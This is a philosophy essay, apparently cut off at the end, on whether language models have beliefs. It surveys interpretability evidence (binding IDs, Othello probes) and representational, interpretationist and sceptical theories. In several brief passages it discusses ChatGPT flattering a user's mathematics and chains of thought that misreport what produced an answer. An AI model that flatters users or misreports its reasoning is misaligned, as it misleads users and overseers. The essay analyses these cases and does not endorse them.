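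Success on such tests could still come from shallow shortcuts, so other researchers have looked at the mechanisms inside. Suppose a prompt says that Greg lives in Italy and Carla lives in Peru. To answer a question about Greg, the model has to link him to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that on tasks like this, language models use what they call binding IDs. A binding ID is a vector that works as a tag, and the model adds the same tag to everything that belongs together:

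- Greg + tag 1, Italy + tag 1
- Carla + tag 2, Peru + tag 2

The tags occupy their own part of activation space, the binding subspace, so a model can compare them without confusing them with information about Greg or Italy. Because the model adds the tags instead of multiplying, the vectors keep the same number of dimensions.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used this mechanism in 2024 to read propositions from a model's activations. One probe detected names, another detected countries, and a third checked which names and countries had matching values in the binding subspace. The system then produced an output such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method works only for categories that the researchers have chosen in advance. The tag also doesn't specify whether Greg lives in Italy or was born there, so the relation has to come from another source. Still, the model keeps Greg's country apart from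 Carla's, so it has the effect of the separable constituents that the logical view requires.

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a harder kind of binding. They trained a transformer on small programs in which one variable takes its value from another, as in a = 7, b = a, c = b. To find the value of c, the model has to follow the chain back to 7. By intervening on its activations, they found that the model had learned to use its vector space as a kind of addressable memory. Some of its attention heads moved information between positions according to the structure of the program, whatever the variables and values were. Before it developed this general method, the model had relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents.

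This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to follow a rule that applies to any content, but not that models trained on ordinary text do so reliably. Millière and Buckner cite work in which language models formed a general mechanism for syllogisms, but conflicting knowledge of the world could override it. People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, so a failure of this kind does not rule out belief. The "reversal curse" looks more worrying. Models that had learned a fact as "A is B" often could not use it as "B is A". A person who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus does not usually have to learn separately that Phosphorus is Hesperus.

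The evidence on separability is better. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, reached its answers and found that it combined separately stored facts when a question needed more than one. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, requires one fact about Dallas and another about Texas. The researchers also found that the same internal features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate machinery handled the wording. This is evidence against the idea that the model stores only sentences, and it suggests how two sentences in different languages could express one belief.

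### What makes a vector about anything

In the example of Ann and Bob, (1, 0) stood for Ann because we said so. Nobody assigns meanings to the activation vectors of a language model, so if one of them represents Ann, something else must make it do so. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein review the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each.

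On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given that state is 1, under suitable background conditions. Other theorists require only that the state make p more probable. A probe can test whether a network's activations carry such information. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representation is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special barrier to it.

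However, a system can carry information without using it, which is why Fodor required a representation to have causal powers within the system. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could compute the board. Li and colleagues tested whether the board information had causal powers by editing the activations so that the probe read a different colour on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as direct evidence that the model uses the information.

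Causal theories add that a state must have the right kind of cause. On Fodor's version, the concept of a zebra represents zebras even though a painted mule can also trigger it, since mules trigger it only because zebras do. Cats affect a text-only model indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this may be enough, and that we already accept indirect connections elsewhere. For example, a barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Sceptics who think meaning requires direct contact with the world disagree, but causal theories alone do not prove them right.

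Fodor also thought that representations must interact roughly as reasons do in ordinary thinking. The evidence that this happens in language models is weaker. Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 stories about improvised objects, such as thick cloth tied to a stick, and asked whether each object counted as a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's structure and how someone used it than to why its maker had made it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that GPT-4 may have built a causal model of such objects, although Musker and Pavlick did not draw that conclusion. Even the Othello model may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

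On structural theories, a representation works like a map, in which relations between the symbols mirror relations between the places. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 the names of several reds, each with the three numbers computers use to specify the colour, and it could then predict the numbers for blues. They repeated the test with the whole colour space rotated, so that GPT-3 could not just recall the usual numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as evidence of representation, but they accept that structure alone cannot determine what a state is about, since many things can share a structure. Millière and Buckner add that the system's success at a task must depend on the correspondence between its states and what they represent.

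Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer could not see which state the process was in, but could assign each state a probability and update it after every token. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to 1 and fix a point in a triangle. The researchers found the geometry of these ideal probabilities in the transformers' activations, even when it formed a fractal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this as the transformer's credences about the hidden state. If they are right, a network can encode how likely something is in a vector without first forming a sentence about it. But these transformers were trained on artificial data, so we can't assume that a chatbot has similarly well-structured credences about real-world topics such as chemtrails.

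All of these theories have trouble with error. If flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do too, we could say that the state represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Teleosemantic theories choose between these descriptions by holding that a state represents whatever selection has given it the function of tracking. Toads, for example, have states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies.

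Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection, because it keeps weights that reduce the model's errors much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. They do not think it matters that evolution starts from random mutations while training adjusts the weights directly towards lower error. A harder objection is that pre-training rewards predicting text, so it might give internal states only the function of tracking text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be an efficient way to predict what people write about it.

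Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that post-training can connect a model's internal states to the world. People rank a model's answers partly by factual accuracy, so training favours internal states that help produce accurate answers. Those states can then acquire the function of representing the world. If so, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent things outside language, and having them would not be enough.

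The argument is strongest for subjects on which the people ranking the responses can check the facts. Elsewhere they can reward only what seems accurate to them, so selection can favor either a state that tracks the truth or one that tracks what people will accept. ChatGPT's praise for Allan Brooks's mathematics could have come from either. The second kind of state would also represent something real, the audience, and would be more useful than the first for persuading people regardless of the truth.

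With a theory of what a state should track, we can test whether an error comes from misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammatical number. Suppose a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. We first check whether the probe reads "plural" from its activations. If so, we change the activations until the probe reads "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, we have some evidence that it erred because it had represented the subject as plural.

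Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs. They also accept that systems can meet these conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Their case is convincing if "content" is used in a modest sense that also covers the state for grammatical number. The theories explain what a vector is about, but not whether the model accepts, doubts or merely imagines it.

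### From content to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, that aims to explain a system through its attitudes to propositions. Most work on the inner mechanisms of networks has focused on concepts. But if the concepts of killing and humans are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so we need to know the proposition. We also need to know the attitude, because believing that a war has begun is very different from having a war as a goal.

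Chalmers's central challenge is "thought logging". A thought logger would take all the computational facts about a system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they change. A simplified log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then the judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No log could be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting users search for the attitudes that interest them.

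He finds that each of the current methods lacks something that thought logging needs:

- Causal tracing disrupts a model's activations and then restores some of them to find where it handles a particular fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Researchers can even use it to implant a false fact. But it deals with one chosen fact at a time, and the results can depend on wording.
- Probes also need a list of propositions in advance. To train them, researchers must know which propositions are true, which is easy for a game board and much harder for most subjects.
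- Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-describe activation vectors using a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at once. They do not need a list in advance. One version for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But most features that researchers can interpret seem to be concepts, and a list of active concepts does not show how they combine.
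- Chains of thought already consist of sentences and sometimes state goals or probabilities, but they can leave out or misreport what produced the answer.

Some newer tools do not need a separate probe for each proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein cite "activation oracles" (2026), language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracles' answers still need checking, and to check an answer about whether a model believes something, we need to know what would make it correct.

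To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers allows a log to contain "generalized propositional attitudes". These include a thermostat's representation that the room is at 60 degrees and its goal of 70. This is reasonable if we want to predict what a system will do. But it means that a successful thought logger could list many of a language model's attitudes without showing whether any of them were beliefs in the ordinary sense.

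None of the methods in Chalmers's list has a general way to identify attitudes either. Probes fit belief-like states best, and nobody knows how to extend them to goals without an independent way to tell what the goals are. Chalmers suggests looking at how a system acts, because he thinks part of what it means to have beliefs and desires is tending to do what you believe will bring about what you want. In the chess log, winning is a goal because the program chooses moves that would lead to a win if its judgements were true. The same vector for "I win this game" could be part of a prediction in a program that was trying to lose.

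## The behavioural view: a belief is what makes conduct predictable

Chalmers's chess log lists winning as a goal because of the moves the program chooses. Interpretationists think that beliefs and desires require only facts of this kind, about what a system does and would do. Something inside the system has to produce its behaviour, but on their view it could be stored sentences, vectors or a mechanism nobody has thought of.

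In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's composition, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. This is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will pursue its goals based on its beliefs.

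Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to an agent. We first assume that it believes all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. If someone watched a gun being loaded, we assume they believe it is loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones, who is clever, told him so. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the agent thinks will help it get them. We assume perfect rationality and then lower our expectations where the agent's behaviour requires it.

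Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thinks this makes belief objective, since a strategy either works or doesn't. He also explains why beliefs seem so much like stored sentences. Language often forces us to state our convictions more precisely than we hold them, and we then mistake the statement for the conviction. For example, a diner who orders baked beans has no number in mind, but would have to come up with one if the waiter asked "How many?"

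Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, reached a similar view by asking how we could interpret a speaker whose language we did not know. Suppose she utters the same words whenever it rains. We can take them to mean "it is raining" only if we assume that she believes it is raining, so we have to work out her meanings and her beliefs together. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about her meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn", a phrase quoted in *AI Wellbeing*. David Lewis began with folk psychology, the everyday theory we use to explain one another's actions. As *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) explains, he held that our beliefs and desires must be whatever would make folk psychology true, or near enough. Folk psychology assumes that people are more or less rational, so on Lewis's view having beliefs requires some rationality.

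Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this tradition to language models, partly to explain how models can use names they have made up. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) state the view for chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, predictive success is sufficient, whatever the system's internal workings, and also necessary. A model whose activations perfectly separated true statements from false ones would have no beliefs if that separation did not affect its actions.

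*AI Wellbeing* applies interpretationism to characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, planned each character's day. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans. Without the goal, these conversations would have little in common. The researchers had written the goal into the character's description, but interpretationists think a desire can have any origin, just as our desire to eat comes from evolution.

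### Why the inside might not matter

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a version of superficialism, the related view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface and not on their neural or low-level cognitive architecture. In his version, the surface consists of dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain conscious experiences, and to enter further cognitive states, as when we draw a conclusion. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair, and so on. Beliefs are like personality traits in this respect. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain they have.

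In his best argument, Schwitzgebel imagines people who have all our dispositions but a very different architecture. Even if we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and that Jordan, who is one of these people, "schmelieves" it, we would still want a word for what they have in common, because that is our reason not to buy either of them dungarees. We would use the same word for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know. Schwitzgebel thinks that "believe" is already this word, or ought to be.

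This is a strong argument against making any inner format part of the definition of belief. Inner structure is still relevant as evidence, though. We observe only a small sample of what anyone would do, and a few remarks tell us a lot about Trina because we assume she is built much like other people. We can't assume this of a language model, so we have to test more of its behaviour or look inside.

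Since Schwitzgebel's surface includes conscious experience, he regards a system with no experience as at best an in-between case of a believer. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he defines "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets these conditions, which he intends to be imprecise:

- It consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly.
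- It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know.
- It commonly combines P with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to its answers.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He judged that it had no belief* on the subject, though models of that time did meet the conditions for widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Models and their error rates have changed since then, but the example shows that we have to apply the conditions to each proposition separately.

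He expects the asterisk to disappear from ordinary speech. Suppose a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left some pills yesterday, finds that someone has moved them, and asks who did it. We will naturally say that it went there because it believed the pills were there. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for much the same purpose. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that such explanations are hollow because they keep the vocabulary of psychology without its content, but we could still use them to predict which drawer the robot would open.

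### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from an observation instead of a theory of mind. When we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. Their second premise is that mental states come as a connected whole:

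1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how those meanings combine.
2. Anything we can rely on for correct answers to varied questions about a subject has some knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
5. Anything that acts has intentions that guide its actions.
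6. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
7. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Links 2 and 3 take us from ChatGPT's reply to its belief that Paris is the capital of France, and links 4 and 5 take us from the reply to an intention, presumably to answer the question. Cappelen and Dever claim only that each state is good evidence of the next, not that the links hold by definition. They imagine someone, Adam, who agrees that Claude has answered his question about Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that we use exams to find out what students know, and that Adam needs a reason to treat Claude differently.

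Cappelen and Dever defend the observation by claiming that people are very good at telling things with minds from things without them. If pressed, they would put our reliability well above 99%. They count the early chatbot ELIZA as only a minor exception, because its canned replies did not fool anyone for long. But our successes are mostly with people, animals, and objects that don't talk, such as refrigerators. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long, fluent conversation was a person. We could therefore have achieved this record by treating fluent conversation as proof of a mind, and that method would fail on any fluent system without one. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we are just good at recognising people, and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on bodies, but many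 of those creatures talk, so we may still be relying on conversation.

The argument also depends on what "answers" means. In a thin sense, a pocket calculator reliably answers questions about multiplication, and few people would conclude that it knows or intends anything. In a thick sense, to answer is to perform a speech act in response to a question one has understood. The links to knowledge and intention are then much more plausible, but a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT answers questions in this sense. Cappelen and Dever think we can simply see that it does. The seven links offer little help to someone who can't see it, because they only show how much follows if the observation is correct.

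### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, it looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could converse as well as a thoughtful person, but most people intuitively think it believes nothing.

Nobody could build such a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But interpretationism is usually a claim about what belief is, so an imaginary counterexample still counts against it.

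Interpretationists can accept that Blockhead has beliefs. Schwitzgebel points out that, on purely behavioural views, even a figure made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who believed it. Interpretationists can instead adopt what *AI Wellbeing* calls supplemented interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough only if certain background conditions hold. Pure interpretationism has no such conditions. One condition might be that the system does not store its replies one by one. Systems that use stored sentences or activation vectors could meet it, so belief would still need no particular format. But belief would depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, which is a small concession to representationalism.

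Cappelen and Dever have a different reply, because they treat behaviour only as evidence of belief. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, he could be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. A sceptic would have to identify what Blockhead lacks and then show that language models lack it too. The obvious candidate is that Blockhead never works anything out. But a language model with a trillion weights can't store 10⁴⁷⁰ separate replies, so it has to compute most of them, reusing the same weights.

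### More than one interpretation

Another objection is that the same behaviour may fit several interpretations equally well. For example, ChatGPT's praise for Allan Brooks's mathematics fits both sincere belief and flattery.

More evidence might settle that case, but some rival interpretations agree about every choice an agent could make. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain is 0.5. Having an umbrella is worth 4 to it if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. The expected value of taking the umbrella is then

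0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5.

Now suppose instead that its credence in rain is 0.8 and that the two values are 2.5 and −2.5. The expected value is

0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 1.5.

If we also multiply the values of all the agent's other options by 5/8 for rain and 5/2 for dry weather, the two interpretations predict the same choices, although the agent expects rain under only one of them.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues against Chalmers's proposed thought logger using a general problem that goes back to Quine and Davidson. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, there may be no unique list of beliefs and desires for the logger to recover, and its output will depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

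Decision theorists have such a constraint for simple cases. Wilder cites the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected value relative to some set of credences. Savage obtained a unique set by assuming, in effect, that an outcome's value does not depend on the state of the world, which rules out the adjustment in the umbrella example. Wilder also argues that we need a standard for what an agent ought to believe, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can make any behaviour look rational.

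Testing behaviour in more varied situations can also narrow the options. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede suggest changing the practical stakes and the evidence separately to see which affects what a model treats as true. They doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance.

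Some indeterminacy will probably remain, as it does for people. Davidson thought this was no worse than being able to give a temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. His comparison fits some rival interpretations but not the two in the Brooks case, because ChatGPT was lying according to one and sincere according to the other. The problem is also more serious for chatbots than for people. Dennett's method can start from the assumption that people want survival, food and comfort, but there is no agreed list of what a chatbot wants. We might interpret it as wanting to help, to win approval or just to continue the text, and each choice would change which beliefs best explain what it writes.

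### Thermostats

Critics also complain that interpretationism attributes belief too readily. Stich remarks in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object will count as what Dennett calls an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. Dennett himself describes a thermostat as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and a clam as staying shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. He also recalls an electrician explaining to him that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

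One response is to accept some of these cases. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and does not require consciousness or intelligence. But if even a thermostat might have beliefs, the conclusion that ChatGPT has them is much less interesting.

A better response is to limit when the intentional stance applies. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett holds that being interpretable as a believer is enough only when the interpretation explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Jonathan Bennett draws a similar line in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees, but saying that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett argues that when a single mechanical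 account matches the intentional one like this, the mechanical account should prevail and the intentional one is false.

Under this test, the better explanation can depend on who is explaining. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Someone who knew nothing about switches might best predict a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as a believer. Bennett's version avoids this dependence because it turns on whether a simple mechanical account exists, not on who knows of it.

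A language model also has a mechanical description, consisting of its weights and the rules for using them. In one sense this is a single account of everything the model does, but physics might give the same kind of account of a person. Unlike the thermostat's two temperatures, the model's mechanical description can't be used to predict a reply without in effect running the model. The hypothesis that the model believes Paris is the capital of France is short, and it predicts quiz answers, travel plans and how the model will respond to a user who insists on Lyon. Whether a model passes the test therefore depends on how well such hypotheses predict what it does, which Smolin and Wilder have tried to measure.

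## The sceptical view: language models produce text and believe nothing

Sceptics can accept that saying a model "believes Paris is the capital of France" is a good way to predict its replies. They think belief requires more than predictive success, but disagree about what else it requires. Some say that models lack a connection to truth, and others that they lack contact with the world or intentions behind their words.

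### What training rewards

If we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. We do the same when we type "Twinkle twinkle" and get "little star", or "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and get "the Shire". To us, the first answer is a fact about the world, the second is part of a rhyme, and the third is a fact about a novel, but the task of predicting text is the same in all three cases.

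Shanahan's main target is the bare model, the trained network without the software that turns it into a chatbot. We might say it knows that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he thinks it is a category mistake to conclude that it knows Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model can also predict that "star" follows "Twinkle, twinkle, little", even though the completed phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

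On this account, post-training makes little difference. Shanahan imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people admire and others despise. A pre-trained model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either praise or an insult. If human raters prefer neutral answers, post-training will make "well-known politician" more likely. But we are still asking which words are likely, now favouring words the raters would approve of.

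Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that explaining an output by prediction need not compete with explaining it by belief. A person's neurons can explain why she says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and so can her belief that it is. Sceptics who think "it only predicts tokens" rules out belief must either accept that "it's only neurons firing" rules it out for people, or explain the difference. Predicting text can also involve other tasks, such as doing a sum to continue "2 + 2 =" or drawing a conclusion to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". We cannot tell from a network's training objective whether it has learned to reason its way to these answers.

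Grzankowski and colleagues add that the sceptical explanation predicts very little. A model is predicting tokens whether it answers "Burundi" or "Kenya", so the explanation fits either answer. They accept that facts about training sometimes undermine the evidence. Models learn from many human descriptions of conscious experience, which could explain why a model describes itself as conscious even if it isn't. For the same reason, a chatbot's statement "I firmly believe this" is weak evidence of belief. Using the supposed belief to answer an unfamiliar question would be better evidence.

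Shanahan also claims that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. This is too strong, since the Othello network was trained only to predict moves and still developed internal states that tracked the board. Sceptics have a better argument, which is that a state could track the facts without counting as mistaken when it fails to match them.

### Truth as the standard for belief

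*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difference between believing and imagining. Someone who has never worked in a kitchen can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if they believe it, their belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes them a more confident cook. So truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for every state that represents the world.

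Hofweber and colleagues grant that a pre-trained model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that these states have the wrong standard of correctness to be beliefs. Training adjusts them to predict text, so they are correct if they help to do that. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would be correct by this standard, so it would not be a belief.

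This conclusion applies only to models trained purely to predict ordinary text. In post-training, raters can reward answers they judge truthful, and truth may then become part of what the model's states are for. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that connecting a model to a camera, or pre-training it on text selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

If this is right, contradictions are faults in some models but not in others. Ordinary text contains many contradictions, so a pre-trained model that reproduces them is working correctly. They are faults in a model held to a standard of truth, because two contradictory states can't both be true.

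The argument would also count against animal beliefs. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and a rabbit that takes every rustling bush for a fox may outlive one that waits for better evidence. By the same reasoning, the rabbit's state would be correct if it helped the rabbit survive, so it would not be a belief about foxes. We could reply that the state helps by tracking foxes and therefore has the function of tracking them. But Goldstein and Levinstein can say the same of a pre-trained model's states, which may help it predict text by tracking the world. The comparison is imperfect, because a good predictor should reproduce a popular error that fills the training text, whereas a rabbit gains nothing from copying other rabbits' mistakes about foxes. So the argument is strongest for subjects that people often get wrong, and much weaker for those they usually get right, such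 as the capital of France.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate credences from token probabilities. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of all the answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". If ds(p) is the total for answers that disagree, the model's credence in p is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

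Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, other ways of agreeing 0.1, all ways of disagreeing 0.1, and evasive answers 0.2. By this method, its credence is 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. This solves the problem that different tokens can express the same answer. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that the method won't work for a model that can lie, because it treats answers as sincere. It would also give the wrong result for a model that was playing a role.

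### Words without contact with the world

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that exposure to text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises their thought experiment about a highly intelligent octopus. The octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually takes one person's place. It can keep up a plausible social exchange, but it fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe, as it might when the other person asks for help with something they have just found on the beach. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus has learned how words follow one another, but not how they relate to what speakers intend to communicate.

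In 2021, Bender and other colleagues added that a language model's training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", so its text cannot be based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a language model could well learn to represent people's states of mind, especially in post-training, which rewards it for satisfying their preferences. If so, describing the training data isn't enough to support the 2021 argument, which also needs evidence that models have not learned this.

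A different reply is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano because she acquired his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can acquire names in the same way, since they learn from words "with particular histories of meaningful use".

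If belief about something required direct contact with it, hardly anyone alive would have beliefs about Peano. But Lucy has met other people, including a maths teacher, while a text-only model has met nobody. The example shows that a speaker does not need contact with everything she talks about, but it leaves open whether she needs contact with something.

For some words, their role in reasoning might be enough to give them meaning. On one theory, to mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B together, and each of them from "A and B". A model could do this without ever seeing anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern, and that the pattern expresses conjunction only if A and B already mean something. This is a good objection to starting with logic alone, but it doesn't apply if some of the model's other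 words have meaning.

### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what language models write is meaningless. In their view, a person's words have literal meaning only if she has certain intentions, and language models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most of us to judge that Sita has said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. So her intention seems to determine what "bat" means. They argue that all words depend on intentions similarly, because speakers need them to pick out one set of linguistic conventions rather than another. For example, "There is something in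 the boot" could be about a car in British English, but would be about footwear in Canadian English. The intentions need not be explicit. Sita means the animal if a thought involving her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They defend the second premise by arguing that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the embedding but not of the activation vectors in later layers, where "bat" can have one vector after "The cricketer picked up his" and another after "Hanging from the roof of the cave was a". They also argue that a model giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place, only of which tokens go together. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined separately stored facts about Dallas and Texas.

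They also argue that a transformer has no way of knowing it is dealing with language, because it operates on vectors that could just as well encode proteins or brain scans. The same argument would apply to humans, yet people can tell sights from sounds even though neurons transmit similar electrical signals from the eyes and the ears.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen think that if reference requires any intention, a general one to belong to a linguistic community is enough. They admit that they have no clear argument for or against models being able to have this intention. In 2021, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of its information, even if it has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source for that name in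 the training text, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. Cappelen and Dever's principle does seem to have this result, because it mentions only training. But we could extend it to the conversation, where the customer's own details are the source of what the chatbot writes about him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why a chatbot's replies seem meaningful by comparing them to the trail of an ant that accidentally traces an English sentence in the sand. We interpret the sentence as if a competent speaker had written it, and we can often acquire knowledge by treating a chatbot's replies the same way. The comparison leaves out the important difference that the ant, unlike a chatbot, could not answer questions about its sentence.

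Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, the model could still have beliefs. A dog's bark has no literal meaning, but the dog may believe that someone is at the door. The argument counts against models having beliefs only if they lack the necessary concepts, and we have to judge whether they do by evidence about their internal states.

### Borrowed meaning and new names

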